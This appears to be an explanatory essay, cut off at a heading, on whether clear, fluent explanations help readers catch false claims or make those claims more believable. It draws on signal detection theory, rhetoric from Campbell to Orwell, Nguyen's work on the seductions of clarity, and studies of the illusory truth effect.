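# Whether clear, fluent explanations make false claims easier to detect or more believable

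## What do clarity, fluency and error detection mean?

Philosophers, psychologists and writing teachers disagree about how clear prose affects a reader's judgement. Some argue that it exposes errors, because readers can test a claim when they see exactly what it is, whereas vague or inflated language can hide mistakes. Others argue that readers mistake ease of reading for truth, so they believe a false account in smooth, well-ordered prose that they would have questioned if it were clumsily written. The question now matters in practice because AI systems write fluent explanations, both right and wrong, for anyone who asks.

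Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguous terms. "Clear" can refer to several properties, and a text may have one without the others. "Readers believed it more" may mean that they accepted more claims, both true and false, or that they got worse at telling true claims from false ones.

### Fluency, explicitness, checkability

In *Scientific, Poetic, and Philosophical Clarity*, the philosopher McGuiggan (2022) distinguishes the clarity of a writer's own thought, the fit between wording and subject, the fit between wording and audience, and the clarity of the presentation, including pronunciation and typeface. A speaker can be clear in some of these ways but not others, as when someone speaks eloquent, perfectly pronounced English to a listener who knows no English. McGuiggan sorts clarity by where it arises, but for a reader deciding whether a text is right, it is more useful to sort it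 by how it affects that decision, which gives three terms.

Fluency is how easy a text feels to take in, whatever the cause. It can come from large type, short words, a familiar subject or having read the same sentence the day before. It depends on the reader as well as the text, so the same page may be fluent for a chemist and difficult for someone who knows little chemistry.

Explicitness is a property of the text. It is the degree to which the text states its terms, premises and steps so that a reader can identify and question each one. McGuiggan describes something similar in his account of technical terms, which he defines as words that mean only what they are stipulated to mean. A reader who doubts a claim made in such terms can at least find out what the claim is.

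Checkability is how well a particular reader, with limited knowledge and time, can tell a right explanation from a wrong one. It depends on both the text and the reader. Some papers on AI call it legibility.

A small piece of arithmetic shows how far fluency and explicitness can diverge. A driver goes to the coast at 60 kilometres an hour and comes home along the same road at 40. Since she covers the same distance each way, her average speed for the whole trip is 50. That reads easily, and it is wrong. The passage skips the step that matters, which is why equal distances should allow anyone to average the two speeds. They don't, because she spends more time driving at the slower one. Compare a numbered version:

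1. Let the road be 120 kilometres long.
2. The drive out takes 120 ÷ 60 = 2 hours.
3. The drive back takes 120 ÷ 40 = 3 hours.
4. The whole trip is 240 kilometres in 5 hours.
5. The average speed is 240 ÷ 5 = 48 kilometres an hour.

Five pages in this style would be tiring to read, but a reader who doubts the answer can recheck any line. A writer defending 50 just as explicitly would have to state the missing premise, that the average speed over two equal distances is midway between the two speeds. A reader could then test that premise.

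An explanation can state every step and still be hard to check. A reader may be unable to check a fully explicit proof in formal logic because they never learned the notation, or because they know it well but have only ten minutes for four hundred pages. A claim can also be easy to check when no steps are given. Anyone who can do multiplication on paper can check that 17 times 23 is 391.

### Believing more and catching less

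An experiment that tests only wrong explanations can't show whether smoother prose makes errors harder to catch. Suppose readers accept more wrong explanations when these are rewritten in smoother prose. The readers may have become worse at telling right explanations from wrong ones. But they may also have accepted more right explanations if they had been shown any, in which case they could have become more willing to say "right" without losing any ability to discriminate.

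Researchers cannot separate these possibilities by testing people only on wrong items. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, illustrates this with a memory test. A participant studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and answers "yes, I saw that one" every time. The score is perfect, but it is not evidence of memory, because a person with total amnesia who always said yes would get the same score. Researchers would have to mix in new faces to tell the two apart. Wixted adds that researchers still make this mistake surprisingly often.

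The remedy is signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people discriminate from how readily they say yes. Psychologists first used it for faint sounds and lights, and it applies wherever somebody has to sort items of two kinds on imperfect evidence. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, for instance, use it for judgements of whether an argument is valid. For explanations, two numbers carry all the information in a set of yes-or-no judgements:

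- H is the share of right explanations that readers accept.
- F is the share of wrong explanations that readers accept, in other words the false acceptance rate.

In this theory, each explanation gives the reader an impression of rightness, and the reader accepts the explanation if that impression exceeds a threshold. Right explanations give stronger impressions on average than wrong ones, but impressions vary, so the two groups overlap. If the impressions in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and both curves have the same width, H and F are enough to calculate the distance between the curves and the position of the threshold. The calculation uses z, the inverse of the cumulative normal function, which converts a share into a distance in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

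Place the average for wrong explanations at 0, the average for right ones at d′, and the threshold at k. Readers accept the part of each curve that lies above k. For wrong explanations this makes k equal to −z(F). For right explanations it makes the distance from k up to their average, d′ − k, equal to z(H). Putting the two together gives the measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A threshold that favours neither answer would stand halfway between the curves, at d′/2. The criterion, c, is the distance of the actual threshold from that halfway point, and substituting for k and d′ gives

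c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

A d′ of 0 means that readers cannot tell correct claims from incorrect ones. A negative c means that they lean towards accepting claims, and a positive c that they lean towards rejecting them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that some authors omit the minus sign when calculating c, which reverses its meaning. They also cite mock-jury research in which different instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, which c measures, but not how well they distinguished the guilty from the innocent, which d′ measures.

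### One set of explanations in three wordings

In this invented example, an experimenter has a set of explanations, half of them right and half wrong, and writes each one in an obscure, a smooth and an explicit wording. Separate groups of readers judge them.

| Wording | H | F | d′ | c | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 | 60% |
| Smooth | 75% | 57% | 0.50 | −0.43 | 59% |
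| Explicit | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 | 75% |

Changing the wording from obscure to smooth raises acceptance of right explanations by 15 points and of wrong ones by 17. Sensitivity (d′) hardly changes, which means readers tell right explanations from wrong ones about as well as before. Changing the wording from obscure to explicit also raises acceptance of right explanations by 15 points, but it lowers acceptance of wrong ones by 15, and d′ more than doubles.

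An experimenter who had tested only the wrong explanations would have seen acceptance rates of 40, 57 and 25 per cent and concluded that smooth prose damages error detection. With only the right explanations, the rate would have been 75 per cent for both smooth and explicit wording, and the experimenter would have concluded that the two have the same effect. A low false acceptance rate can also mislead, as another invented case shows. Suppose that a warning printed above the obscure wording lowers H to 43 per cent and F to 25. F is now as low as with the explicit wording, but d′ is still 0.50 and c has risen to 0.43, which means that readers have become more suspicious without getting better at telling right explanations from wrong ones.

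Whether a shift in c does harm depends on how many of the explanations people read are right. If 90 out of 100 are right, readers of the smooth wording would judge about 72 of the 100 correctly, compared with 60 for readers of the obscure wording. If only 10 are right, readers of the smooth wording would judge only about 46 correctly. Readers of the explicit wording would judge 75 correctly in both cases.

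Research on the Bad News game provides a real case of the warning example. In this browser game, players spread misinformation themselves to learn its techniques. In the first evaluation, players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game than before, which its designers took as preliminary evidence of protection. According to *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, a later team also had participants rate three true tweets but did not report those ratings. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) report in *Re-examining the bad news game* that two of them re-analysed the existing data with the true items included. In all but two cases, players had come to doubt news in general and were no better at telling true from false.

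Both exceptions had a flaw. In the original evaluation, the true headlines were so well known that their ratings had almost no room to rise. In an Indian study with 1,002 participants, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated that design with 150 Indian participants but swapped the two sets for about half of them. The gain in discrimination and the rise in general doubt both disappeared. Each of their tests contained only two true headlines, too few to estimate H well, and some other recent experiments have found small gains from the game. Even so, studies of wording need a similar control, because a difference in d′ may come from the explanations themselves unless the same explanations appear in every version.

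More doubt may not help readers, since they may not be gullible to begin with. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled 303 results from 194,438 participants. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, and they erred somewhat more by doubting true news than by believing false news. Most of the items were headlines alone, so the finding may not apply to a page of reasoning.

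d′ stays fixed when the threshold moves only if the impressions made by right and wrong explanations vary equally. Stanislaw and Todorov regard this assumption as particularly suspect, and researchers need graded ratings rather than yes-or-no answers to test it. Shares of 0 or 100 per cent, which are common when each reader judges only a few items, have no finite z and need to be corrected.

A negative c may mean that readers have lowered their threshold for accepting an explanation, or that the wording makes every explanation, right or wrong, seem a little truer while the threshold stays the same. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* leaves a similar question open for the game, whose players may have come to see less truth in the items or may only have used the rating scale differently. People who think that ease feels like truth are claiming that the impression changes, but H and F alone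 cannot show whether they are right. Below, "more accepting" covers both a lower threshold and a stronger impression of truth.

### What an explanation adds to a claim

A headline gives little more than a conclusion. Readers can compare it with what they already know, consider who published it, or go by how it strikes them. An explanation also gives reasons, which readers may be able to assess even when they have no opinion about the conclusion. For example, many people who don't know offhand the average speed of the trip to the coast can still see that 120 divided by 40 is 3.

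An explanation can also give invalid reasons for a true claim. For example, someone might say that 16/64 equals 1/4 because the two sixes cancel. The fractions are equal, but cancelling digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. A reader who answers "right" has judged the claim correctly but the explanation incorrectly. An experimenter therefore has to decide in advance whether readers are judging the claim or the explanation, or H and F will have no clear meaning.

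An explanation can make a reader feel that she has understood, whether or not she has. *The Seductions of Clarity* (Nguyen, 2021) distinguishes understanding, which is a successful grasp of parts of the world and how they relate, from the sense of clarity, which is the experience that usually goes with it. Nguyen uses "clarity" for the experience alone, which is closer to fluency than to explicitness, though a reader can find a text easy to take in without feeling that she has understood its subject. He suggests, only as a plausible hypothesis, that people treat this experience as a sign that they have thought enough about a matter and can move on. If he is right, the reasons in an explanation give the reader something to check, which could raise d′, but the feeling of having understood may stop her before she checks it. For example, a reader who accepted "the same distance each way" had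 everything she needed to find the mistake, but if she felt she had understood, she had no particular reason to look for it.

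## Why do some writers say clear language exposes error and others that it hides it?

Many people believe that summer comes because the Earth is then closer to the Sun. In plain language, they might say, "The Earth's path round the Sun isn't a perfect circle. When we are nearer the Sun we get more heat, and that is summer. When we are farther away, it is winter." In jargon, the same explanation might be, "Seasonal thermal variation is a function of orbital eccentricity, with perihelic increases in insolation modulating hemispheric temperature regimes."

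The explanation is wrong in either wording. Seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis, which leans the northern half towards the Sun in June and the southern half in December. The plain wording makes the error easier to find, because almost anyone can infer from it that the whole planet should have summer when it approaches the Sun. A reader who knows that Australians have summer in December can reject the explanation immediately, but one who doesn't know this, or doesn't think of it, is satisfied because fires are hotter close up. The jargon probably won't satisfy her, but it makes the error harder for the better-informed reader to find. "Hemispheric" suggests that the explanation accounts for both hemispheres, but the sentence leaves unclear whether they have summer at the same time.

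Writers who say clear language exposes error have mostly had in mind readers who know enough about the subject to notice a false claim, while those who say it hides error have worried about readers who don't.

### How nonsense gets past writer and reader

In *The Philosophy of Rhetoric*, the Scottish minister and philosopher Campbell (1776) asked why intelligent people sometimes write meaningless sentences and why other intelligent people read them without noticing. He told a story in which a bishop asked the Spanish poet Lope de Vega to explain a sonnet Lope had written. Lope read it several times and admitted that he didn't understand it.

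Campbell answers that people get used to words as well as to things. After long practice, they use words much as an algebraist uses letters, without thinking at every step about what each one stands for. This usually does no harm. He borrows an example from David Hume. If someone says that in war the weaker side always has recourse to "conquest", where the natural word is "negotiation", a listener notices the mistake before thinking about any actual war, because the words don't normally go together like that. The odd wording makes her doubt the claim, so she thinks about the things themselves and finds out what is wrong.

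This alarm works best on familiar subjects, where the listener knows nearly every proper use of each word. It works badly with words such as "government", "constitution" and "elegance", which have several related senses, so a writer can slide from one to another without anyone noticing. It also works badly with very general words, which are harder to grasp, as "animal" is harder than "lion" and "being" harder than "animal". Campbell compares a misused general word to a foreigner, who would stand out in a small company but can disappear in a crowd. Piled-up metaphors cause similar trouble, because readers seldom look past the literal picture and so don't notice when it has no meaning behind it. In an early observation about fluency, he adds that people who have heard a term often enough can hardly help imagining that they understand it.

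Campbell's claim for plain language is narrower than it may seem. He distinguishes absurdity from nonsense. "Three and two make seven" is absurd because its meaning is false, whereas nonsense has no meaning and so is neither true nor false. He thinks that on familiar subjects downright nonsense will hardly ever fool a person of ordinary understanding, but a plausible falsehood still may. The plain account of the seasons is a plausible falsehood, and it would lack the warning sign Campbell relies on, because every word in it is in its usual place.

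### Long arguments and missing premises

In *Elements of Logic* (first published in 1826), the Oxford logician Whately discussed meaningful but wrong arguments. People complained that the fallacies in logic books were too silly to deceive anyone. Whately replied that a fallacy that wouldn't fool a child in a few sentences "may deceive half the world, if diluted in a quarto volume." He thought the fallacies in logic books look silly because the author has already done the work of detecting them, by setting out each argument in a short and regular form.

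He had seen a long argument that potatoes are not a cheap food. Its author calculated in detail, and perhaps correctly, the yield per acre of potatoes and of wheat, the quantity lost in bran and the cost of grinding. Among these figures, the author slipped in the assumption that potatoes contain only a tenth as much nourishment as the same quantity of bread. The conclusion depended on this assumption, yet a review that was known for scepticism and disliked the author accepted it without question.

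Diluting a false step among many true ones makes it harder to find, even when every step is in plain view. Suppose an argument contains one false step and a reader has the patience to check ten steps, chosen at random. If the argument has 20 steps, she has a 50 per cent chance of checking the false one. If it has 400, her chance falls to 2.5 per cent, even though no single step is harder to check. So spelling out more steps makes an argument easier to check only as far as the reader's time allows. Beyond that point, more detail can make her less likely to find the error.

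Whately was just as wary of steps that an author leaves out. People normally omit obvious premises, and a sophist exploits this habit by omitting the weakest one. Whately's example is a speaker who describes the distress of the country and concludes that its government is tyrannical. The speaker may assume that every distressed country is under a tyranny, which is false. Or he may assume that every country under a tyranny is distressed, which may be true but doesn't prove that this country is under one. He doesn't have to say which, because each listener will supply whichever premise she prefers.

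On this view, a skilled deceiver wants his words to seem as clear and simple as possible while his argument is convoluted. In this report's terms, he wants his writing to be fluent but not explicit.

### Plain words and numbered proofs

Orwell (1946) argued in *Politics and the English Language* that writers who rely on ready-made phrases do less of their own thinking and partly conceal their meaning, not only from readers but from themselves. One of his examples is "pacification", which officials used for the bombing of defenceless villages. He claimed that when writers who give up such phrases make a stupid remark, its stupidity will be obvious even to them.

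Orwell advised writers that simple English would make their stupid remarks obvious, even to themselves, but he did not test this. The claim is plausible for euphemisms, since readers can object more easily to "bombing villages" than to "pacification". It is less plausible for honest mistakes, because someone who believes that the Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons can say so plainly and not notice the error. Orwell's complaint was also partly that stock phrases make political language too easy to write and to accept without question. That ease is a kind of fluency, so his view is close to that of the writers who distrust fluency.

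In *How to Write a Proof* (1995), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport went beyond plain wording and proposed that mathematicians write proofs as numbered steps arranged in levels. Each step has its own short proof, which names the earlier facts it uses, and a reader who doubts a step can go down a level to see the detail. Lamport illustrated the benefit with a half-page proof from a well-known topology textbook, which he had discovered was wrong while expanding it for a class. About twenty years later he reread the original, could find no error, and began to think he had misremembered. He then started rewriting it in numbered steps and found the error again within minutes.

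This is only one anecdote, and Lamport had reason to think the proof contained an error. But it is close to a fair comparison, because the same person read the same proof in two forms. He found the error by rewriting the proof himself, though, and someone who only reads another person's numbered version may not work as hard.

Elizabeth van Nostrand, who writes about checking the claims in non-fiction books, argues in her forum post *Epistemic Legibility* (2022) that being easy to argue with is a virtue in a writer, separate from being right. If a writer who is easy to argue with makes a mistake, other people have a better chance of finding it.

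### What a reader needs in order to catch the error

These writers worried about different things, but they relied on much the same process. With the seasons it goes like this:

1. The text makes a claim definite enough to rule something out. Here the claim is that nearness to the Sun causes summer.
2. The reader draws a consequence from it, namely that both hemispheres have summer at the same time.
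3. She compares the consequence with something she already knows, that Australia has summer in December and Canada has winter.
4. The two conflict, and since she is surer of the calendar than of the explanation, she rejects the explanation.

A reader can take the tilt explanation through the same steps without finding a conflict, so the argument predicts better discrimination between true and false explanations (a higher d′), not just more suspicion of everything.

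To spot the error, the reader has to know the right fact, and a related fact may not be enough. The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, which is summer in Melbourne. Someone there who knew this, but knew only her own seasons, would take it as confirmation that distance from the Sun causes the seasons. If a reader's background beliefs are false, the same process leads her to reject a true explanation. Anyone who thought that Sydney had its summer in July would reject the explanation that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons, and would do so faster the more plainly a teacher put it.

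She also needs a reason to work out what the explanation implies about the two hemispheres. The text doesn't state it, and people rarely work out the consequences of something they regard as settled.

Clear language also can't expose an error if the author omits the step that matters. The plain explanation that summer comes when the Earth is nearer the Sun leaves out how much nearer it gets. The distance is about 147 million kilometres in January and 152 million in July, a difference of roughly 3 per cent. A reader with those figures could ask whether so small a change could turn winter into summer, but without them she may not think to ask.

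When clear language exposes a bad argument for a true claim, people may reject the claim too. Whately observed that people who see an argument refuted tend to think its conclusion refuted as well. His example is someone who argues that God exists because every nation believes it. If an opponent finds a nation that doesn't, the argument ought to count for nothing, but many listeners will think the opponent has disproved God's existence.

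### Persuading people who cannot check

Plato's dialogue *Gorgias* describes an audience without the relevant knowledge. The orator Gorgias boasts that he has visited the sick with his brother, a doctor, and persuaded patients to accept medicine or surgery when the doctor could not. He adds that an assembly choosing a public doctor would pick an orator over a doctor. Socrates gets him to concede that this works only on people who know no medicine. The treatments were presumably the right ones, but Gorgias could have persuaded the patients to accept the wrong ones just as easily, since they couldn't have told the difference.

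In the third book of his *Rhetoric*, Aristotle called clarity the chief virtue of style, because a speech that doesn't make its meaning plain fails at its job. He also advised speakers to hide their effort, because audiences distrust obvious contrivance as they distrust doctored wine. He thought a style that suits the subject makes a speaker believable because listeners draw a faulty inference. They know how people talk when something has really happened to them, so when a speaker talks that way, they conclude that it did happen.

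John Locke gives less support to people who distrust clear prose than his reputation suggests. In the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* he called the devices of eloquence "perfect cheats" that insinuate wrong ideas and mislead the judgement, but he exempted order and clearness. He was attacking ornament, and he assumed that good order by itself would not deceive anyone.

Campbell argued that clarity is as necessary for defending error as for supporting truth, because a speaker has to convey something to his audience whatever he wants them to believe. He made this argument after his chapter on nonsense, in reply to the suggestion that if clear prose helps to convince people of the truth, obscure prose should help to convince them of falsehood. In almost any complicated dispute, there are real facts on both sides. An advocate can draw attention away from the facts that don't suit him by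 making the others vivid, without saying anything false or obscure.

Campbell thought mathematics differed from most other subjects. No true evidence supports a false theorem, so anyone who defends it must use a bad argument, and people will notice the flaw unless the argument is somewhat obscure. On most other subjects, evidence is a matter of degree and each side has some. This limits what Lamport's experience can show, because his method would help a reader see that a step doesn't follow, but not which facts an advocate had chosen to leave out.

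According to Campbell, obscurity helps a deceiver only if the audience doesn't notice it. Listeners who realise they haven't understood become tired and suspicious, so they must mistake the obscurity for sense. To keep this up, the speaker has to mix in glimpses of real meaning.

### Clarity as a signal to stop thinking

None of these older writers explained why a reader with the knowledge to catch an error might still not try. Nguyen's hypothesis is that she may take her sense of clarity as a sign that she has thought enough. In a later lecture, *Hostile Epistemology* (2022), he lists things he had failed to investigate that week, including the vitamins he bought for his children and the background of a doctor he saw at a walk-in clinic. He thinks anyone with limited time has to take short cuts, so he doesn't regard this as laziness, and he objects to philosophers who blame belief in conspiracy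 theories on gullibility or another character flaw.

But other people can exploit a shortcut. In the lecture, Nguyen says he had noticed when buying drink that the better the label's design, the worse the contents, because many new companies belonged to marketing people who cared more about the bottle than the drink. Avoiding well-designed labels saved him time, but for years it also made him miss a good local rye whose distiller had an artist in the family. If enough customers adopted his rule, the marketing people could switch to plain labels. Writers can use plain prose to mislead readers in the same way, as Aristotle's advice about hiding one's art already implied.

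The easiest way to fake clarity is through fluency, with slogans and familiar turns of phrase, though Nguyen admits that this may seem too weak to end an inquiry into anything important. A better imitation copies the experience of understanding. When people come to understand something, scattered facts fit together, and afterwards they can sort new cases quickly, explain them and pass the explanation on to others. So a manipulator designs a set of beliefs with a few simple categories that seem to fit everything. The beliefs only have to satisfy people before they reach the flaws. This works even better if he makes some rival matter confusing, since the confusion draws attention away from those flaws. He will also prefer subjects where mistakes don't show. Bad theories of bridge-building lead to collapsed bridges, but a layperson has no such test for claims about morality or the causes of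 social problems.

He has another advantage over honest explainers, who have to keep the awkward facts in. He can change whatever spoils the effect.

One of Nguyen's two extended examples is the world view of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, as the researchers Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella described it. It divides people into the side of right and its enemies, so a listener can explain any disagreement as the enemy's work. It also includes the prediction that journalists will accuse Limbaugh of lying, so when they do, his followers count the accusation in his favour. Nguyen adds that explaining the accusation away so easily gives them more of the feeling of understanding. A believer in a flat Earth described something similar to CNN, saying that life and the universe now felt "more manageable".

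A belief system of this kind blocks checking at the first step. If an accusation from journalists supports the theory, and their silence would not have counted against it, then nothing journalists do can conflict with it. Such a belief system is easy to state and use, but it doesn't commit people to anything they could discover to be false.

Nguyen's example from universities is harder for defenders of explicitness to answer. At a university where he once taught, lecturers had to enter test results into a database as evidence of "learning outcomes". Scores on a multiple-choice test of critical thinking counted as evidence for outcomes in critical thinking, writing, moral reflection and mathematical reasoning. Those results supported the department's outcomes, which supported the university's, and so on up to its official core values, such as Community. When a lecturer entered new scores,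 every figure up the chain changed. Nguyen could see exactly how his course supported the university's values, and he could give a justification whenever anyone asked.

Almost everything in that chain is explicit. Anyone could ask whether a multiple-choice test measures moral reflection. Nguyen thinks people are unlikely to, because the system works so smoothly for those who use its terms. Someone who tries to describe good teaching in other words will seem less clear than colleagues who quote the figures, and therefore less expert. Nguyen worries that numbers useful for running a university will end up determining what its teachers and students think education is for. He doesn't say that institutions should give up numbers, or that conspiracy theories are always false, since conspiracies do occur.

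Nguyen argues that his hypothesis makes sense of many observations at once, but says it needs more empirical work. Each observation has other explanations. People may hold conspiracy theories because the theories comfort them or mark them as loyal members of a group. The historian Theodore Porter has argued that officials like numbers because numbers sound scientific and objective. Nguyen accepts Porter's account and offers his own in addition. The flat-Earth interviews show that believers enjoy the feeling of understanding, but not that this feeling ended an inquiry that would otherwise have continued.

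### Should people ignore the feeling of understanding?

The philosopher J. D. Trout, whose work Nguyen draws on, thinks that scientists should largely ignore the sense of understanding, because bias corrupts it too easily. They can better judge an explanation by whether it predicts and survives testing. Nguyen replies that this may suit a research community that works over generations, but is little use to someone who must soon decide whom to vote for. He instead recommends a new rule of thumb, which is to look harder at ideas that are a little too satisfying, much as people have learned to be suspicious of food that is a little too delicious.

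Being suspicious of unusually satisfying accounts helps people tell true from false only if such accounts are more often false, or if the suspicion leads people to check them. Otherwise, they will doubt true and false accounts equally, as players of the Bad News game came to doubt true and false headlines alike.

Peter Lipton took a more favourable view of satisfying explanations in *Inference to the Best Explanation*. He distinguished the likeliest explanation, which has the most evidence behind it, from the loveliest, which would give the most understanding if it were true. "Opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power" is very likely but gives almost no understanding, while a conspiracy theory that ties a hundred events to one cause may be lovely but very unlikely. But Lipton thought that people commonly judge an explanation's likelihood partly by its loveliness, and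 that this can be sound reasoning. If he was right, someone who followed Trout's advice outside the laboratory would discard some useful information along with the errors. Whether a listener can ever treat clarity as a reason to believe is a separate question that depends on who is speaking and why.

### Does clarity help truth more than falsehood?

In his essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes between symmetric and asymmetric weapons. A symmetric weapon works equally well for anyone who uses it. His example is violence, since being right doesn't make anyone better at it, and he counts rhetoric as symmetric too. An asymmetric weapon works better for people who are right, and he thinks reasoned debate is one, at least in good conditions.

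Campbell had already described a symmetric weapon in the formal disputations of the medieval schools. A man trained in the technique could defend any position, even on a subject he knew nothing about, and his victory no more settled the question than winning a duel would have. These disputations followed strict logical rules, so an orderly form is not enough to favour the truth. One reason, which Whately noticed, is that a person can follow an argument about X, Y and Z without attaching any meaning to the letters. If he follows an argument about a familiar word just as easily, he may suppose that he understands the word.

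Fluency alone seems to help true and false claims equally, since anyone can use large type and familiar phrases. There is a stronger case that explicitness favours true claims. If an argument's premises are all true and every step is valid, its conclusion is true. So anyone who spells out a complete argument for a false conclusion must include a false premise or an invalid step, which an argument for a true conclusion can avoid. How much this helps depends on how many readers look for the flaw and can recognise it.

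Some invented numbers for the seasons illustrate the dependence. Suppose 40 per cent of readers accept the jargon version of the distance explanation, and 40 per cent accept an equally difficult version of the tilt explanation. In plain wording, 80 per cent accept each explanation, except that readers who think of Australia always reject the distance explanation. The d′ values are calculated for all readers as one group.

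| Wording | Readers who think of Australia | Accept the tilt explanation (H) | Accept the distance explanation (F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | any share | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Plain | 0% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Plain | 25% | 80% | 60% | 0.59 |
| Plain | 50% | 80% | 40% | 1.09 |
| Plain | 75% | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |

When a quarter of readers think of Australia, each side can cite the result as support. Plain wording raises belief in the false explanation from 40 to 60 per cent, but it also makes readers as a group better at telling the true explanation from the false one. Belief in the false explanation falls below its level with jargon only when more than half of readers think of Australia.

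Campbell believed that truth has the advantage in the end. He thought unintelligible talk can confuse an audience and silence objections, but never convinces as fully as a conclusive argument clearly put. His comparison favours the truth most when people hear both sides. A reader who has both the tilt and distance explanations in plain words can see that they conflict about Australia and look it up, while someone who has only the distance explanation has no such prompt to check.

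Nguyen gives two reasons to expect less benefit from clear language. First, a reader only has to remember that fires are hotter close up to follow the distance explanation, but she has to picture a leaning globe travelling round the Sun to follow the tilt explanation, and an honest teacher can't leave out the tilt to make the lesson easier. Second, the wording may affect how many readers check. Suppose half of readers know when Australia has its summer, but a smooth, complete-sounding account leaves half of those with no wish to look further. Then only a quarter of all readers check, and the false acceptance rate is 60 per cent instead of 40.

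## Do statements that are easy to process seem truer?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people are more likely to call a statement true if it is easy to take in. They keep the claim the same but vary how a single sentence looks or sounds, or how often people have encountered it. Repetition reliably makes statements seem somewhat truer. There is less evidence that rhyme does, and the effect of legible colours may be close to zero.

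### Easy and hard colours

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the easier-to-read ones significantly more often than chance.

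The effect was small, with a Cohen's d of about 0.13. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and is a different measure from d′. If impressions of truth follow a bell curve, an average easy-to-read statement would seem truer than about 55 per cent of the hard-to-read ones. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

In 2008, Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke proposed that people respond more to a change in how easy statements are to process than to the ease itself. In their experiment, high-contrast statements seemed truer than low-contrast ones only when the contrast differed from that of the statements just before. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce this result in two online studies, one preregistered. They also varied how many statements in a row had the same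 contrast before it switched. Neither the contrast nor the switch affected judgements of truth.

Aktepe and Heck's participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so equal legibility can't explain the failed replication. After pooling their results with the published ones, the two researchers concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought. An effect of 0.13 is easy to miss, and they replicated the 2008 experiment, not the 1999 one, so legible print may still make a claim seem slightly truer. But the effect is too uncertain to support a general theory of clear prose.

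### Repetition

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino published the first experiment on repetition in 1977. They asked people in successive sessions to rate how true trivia statements were, such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", and repeated some of the statements each time. According to *The truth revisited*, a later paper on the same effect, ratings rose for repeated statements, both true and false, but did not change for new ones.

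*Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect* (Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar experiment in enough detail to calculate d′ and c. Participants saw 60 statements for 3.5 seconds each, spent 15 minutes on another task, and then judged 120 statements, half of them new. The neutral statements included "A Wobbler is a bait used for fishing", which is true, and "The Pentameter is the metre of classical Greek compositions", which is false. The table shows the results on neutral statements for the 18 participants who were not told whether the first 60 statements were true.

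| Statements | True ones judged true (H) | False ones judged true (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 38% | 39% | −0.04 | 0.29 |
| Repeated | 75% | 72% | 0.09 | −0.63 |

The last two columns are rough because they come from the group's averages. Still, these participants could hardly tell true statements from false ones in either row. Having seen a statement once before made them almost twice as likely to call it true, whether it was true or false. The invented smooth wording had the same effect on its readers, but it was weaker.

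Most experiments find a much smaller shift. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites evidence that the effect is much larger when participants aren't told how many of the first statements are false, which may partly explain the gap. But the largest survey of the field gives this explanation little support, since it found that warnings made no reliable difference across studies.

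*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 366 effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, which covered 51 studies up to 2006, found a d of 0.39 when people rated the same statements twice and 0.53 when repeated statements were compared with new ones. Both figures may be too high, because researchers don't always publish null results. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, by Henderson and colleagues, found that 96 per cent of studies reported a significant result. Ye and colleagues also found that less precise studies tended to report larger effects. After correcting for this, they estimated d at 0.37, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44, though they warn that the correction is less accurate when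 studies differ as much as these do.

Repetition raised belief by 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but the difference was not reliable. For news headlines, the effect was only 0.17. Ye and colleagues suggest that this effect is smaller because researchers take less care to choose ambiguous headlines, or because a social media format makes readers wary.

*Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (2026) gives a more cautious estimate. It is a registered replication, meaning that a journal agreed to the plan before the researchers collected the data. Among 296 participants, repetition raised the average truth rating of trivia statements from 2.80 to 2.95 and that of conspiracy statements from 2.83 to 2.91. Both increases were statistically significant, but the larger was only about a sixth of the standard deviation among participants.

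Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the more often people saw a statement, the truer they judged it to be.

Repetition can make a statement seem truer even when the wording changes. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, repeated the content of trivia statements in different words. A participant might read that the second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag, and later that Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to. They also showed the statements in high or low contrast, and asked some of their 264 online participants to judge truth and others to judge beauty. In this experiment and a second one, repetition had more influence on judgments of truth, and contrast had more influence on judgments of beauty.

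Vogel and colleagues took this to mean that people rely on the kind of ease that suits the question. An anonymous reviewer of the 2026 meta-analysis objected to such conclusions in its published *Peer Review File*, because nobody had first adjusted the colours and the repetitions until they felt equally easy. Repetition may simply have made the statements easier to process than contrast did.

### Rhyme and concrete wording

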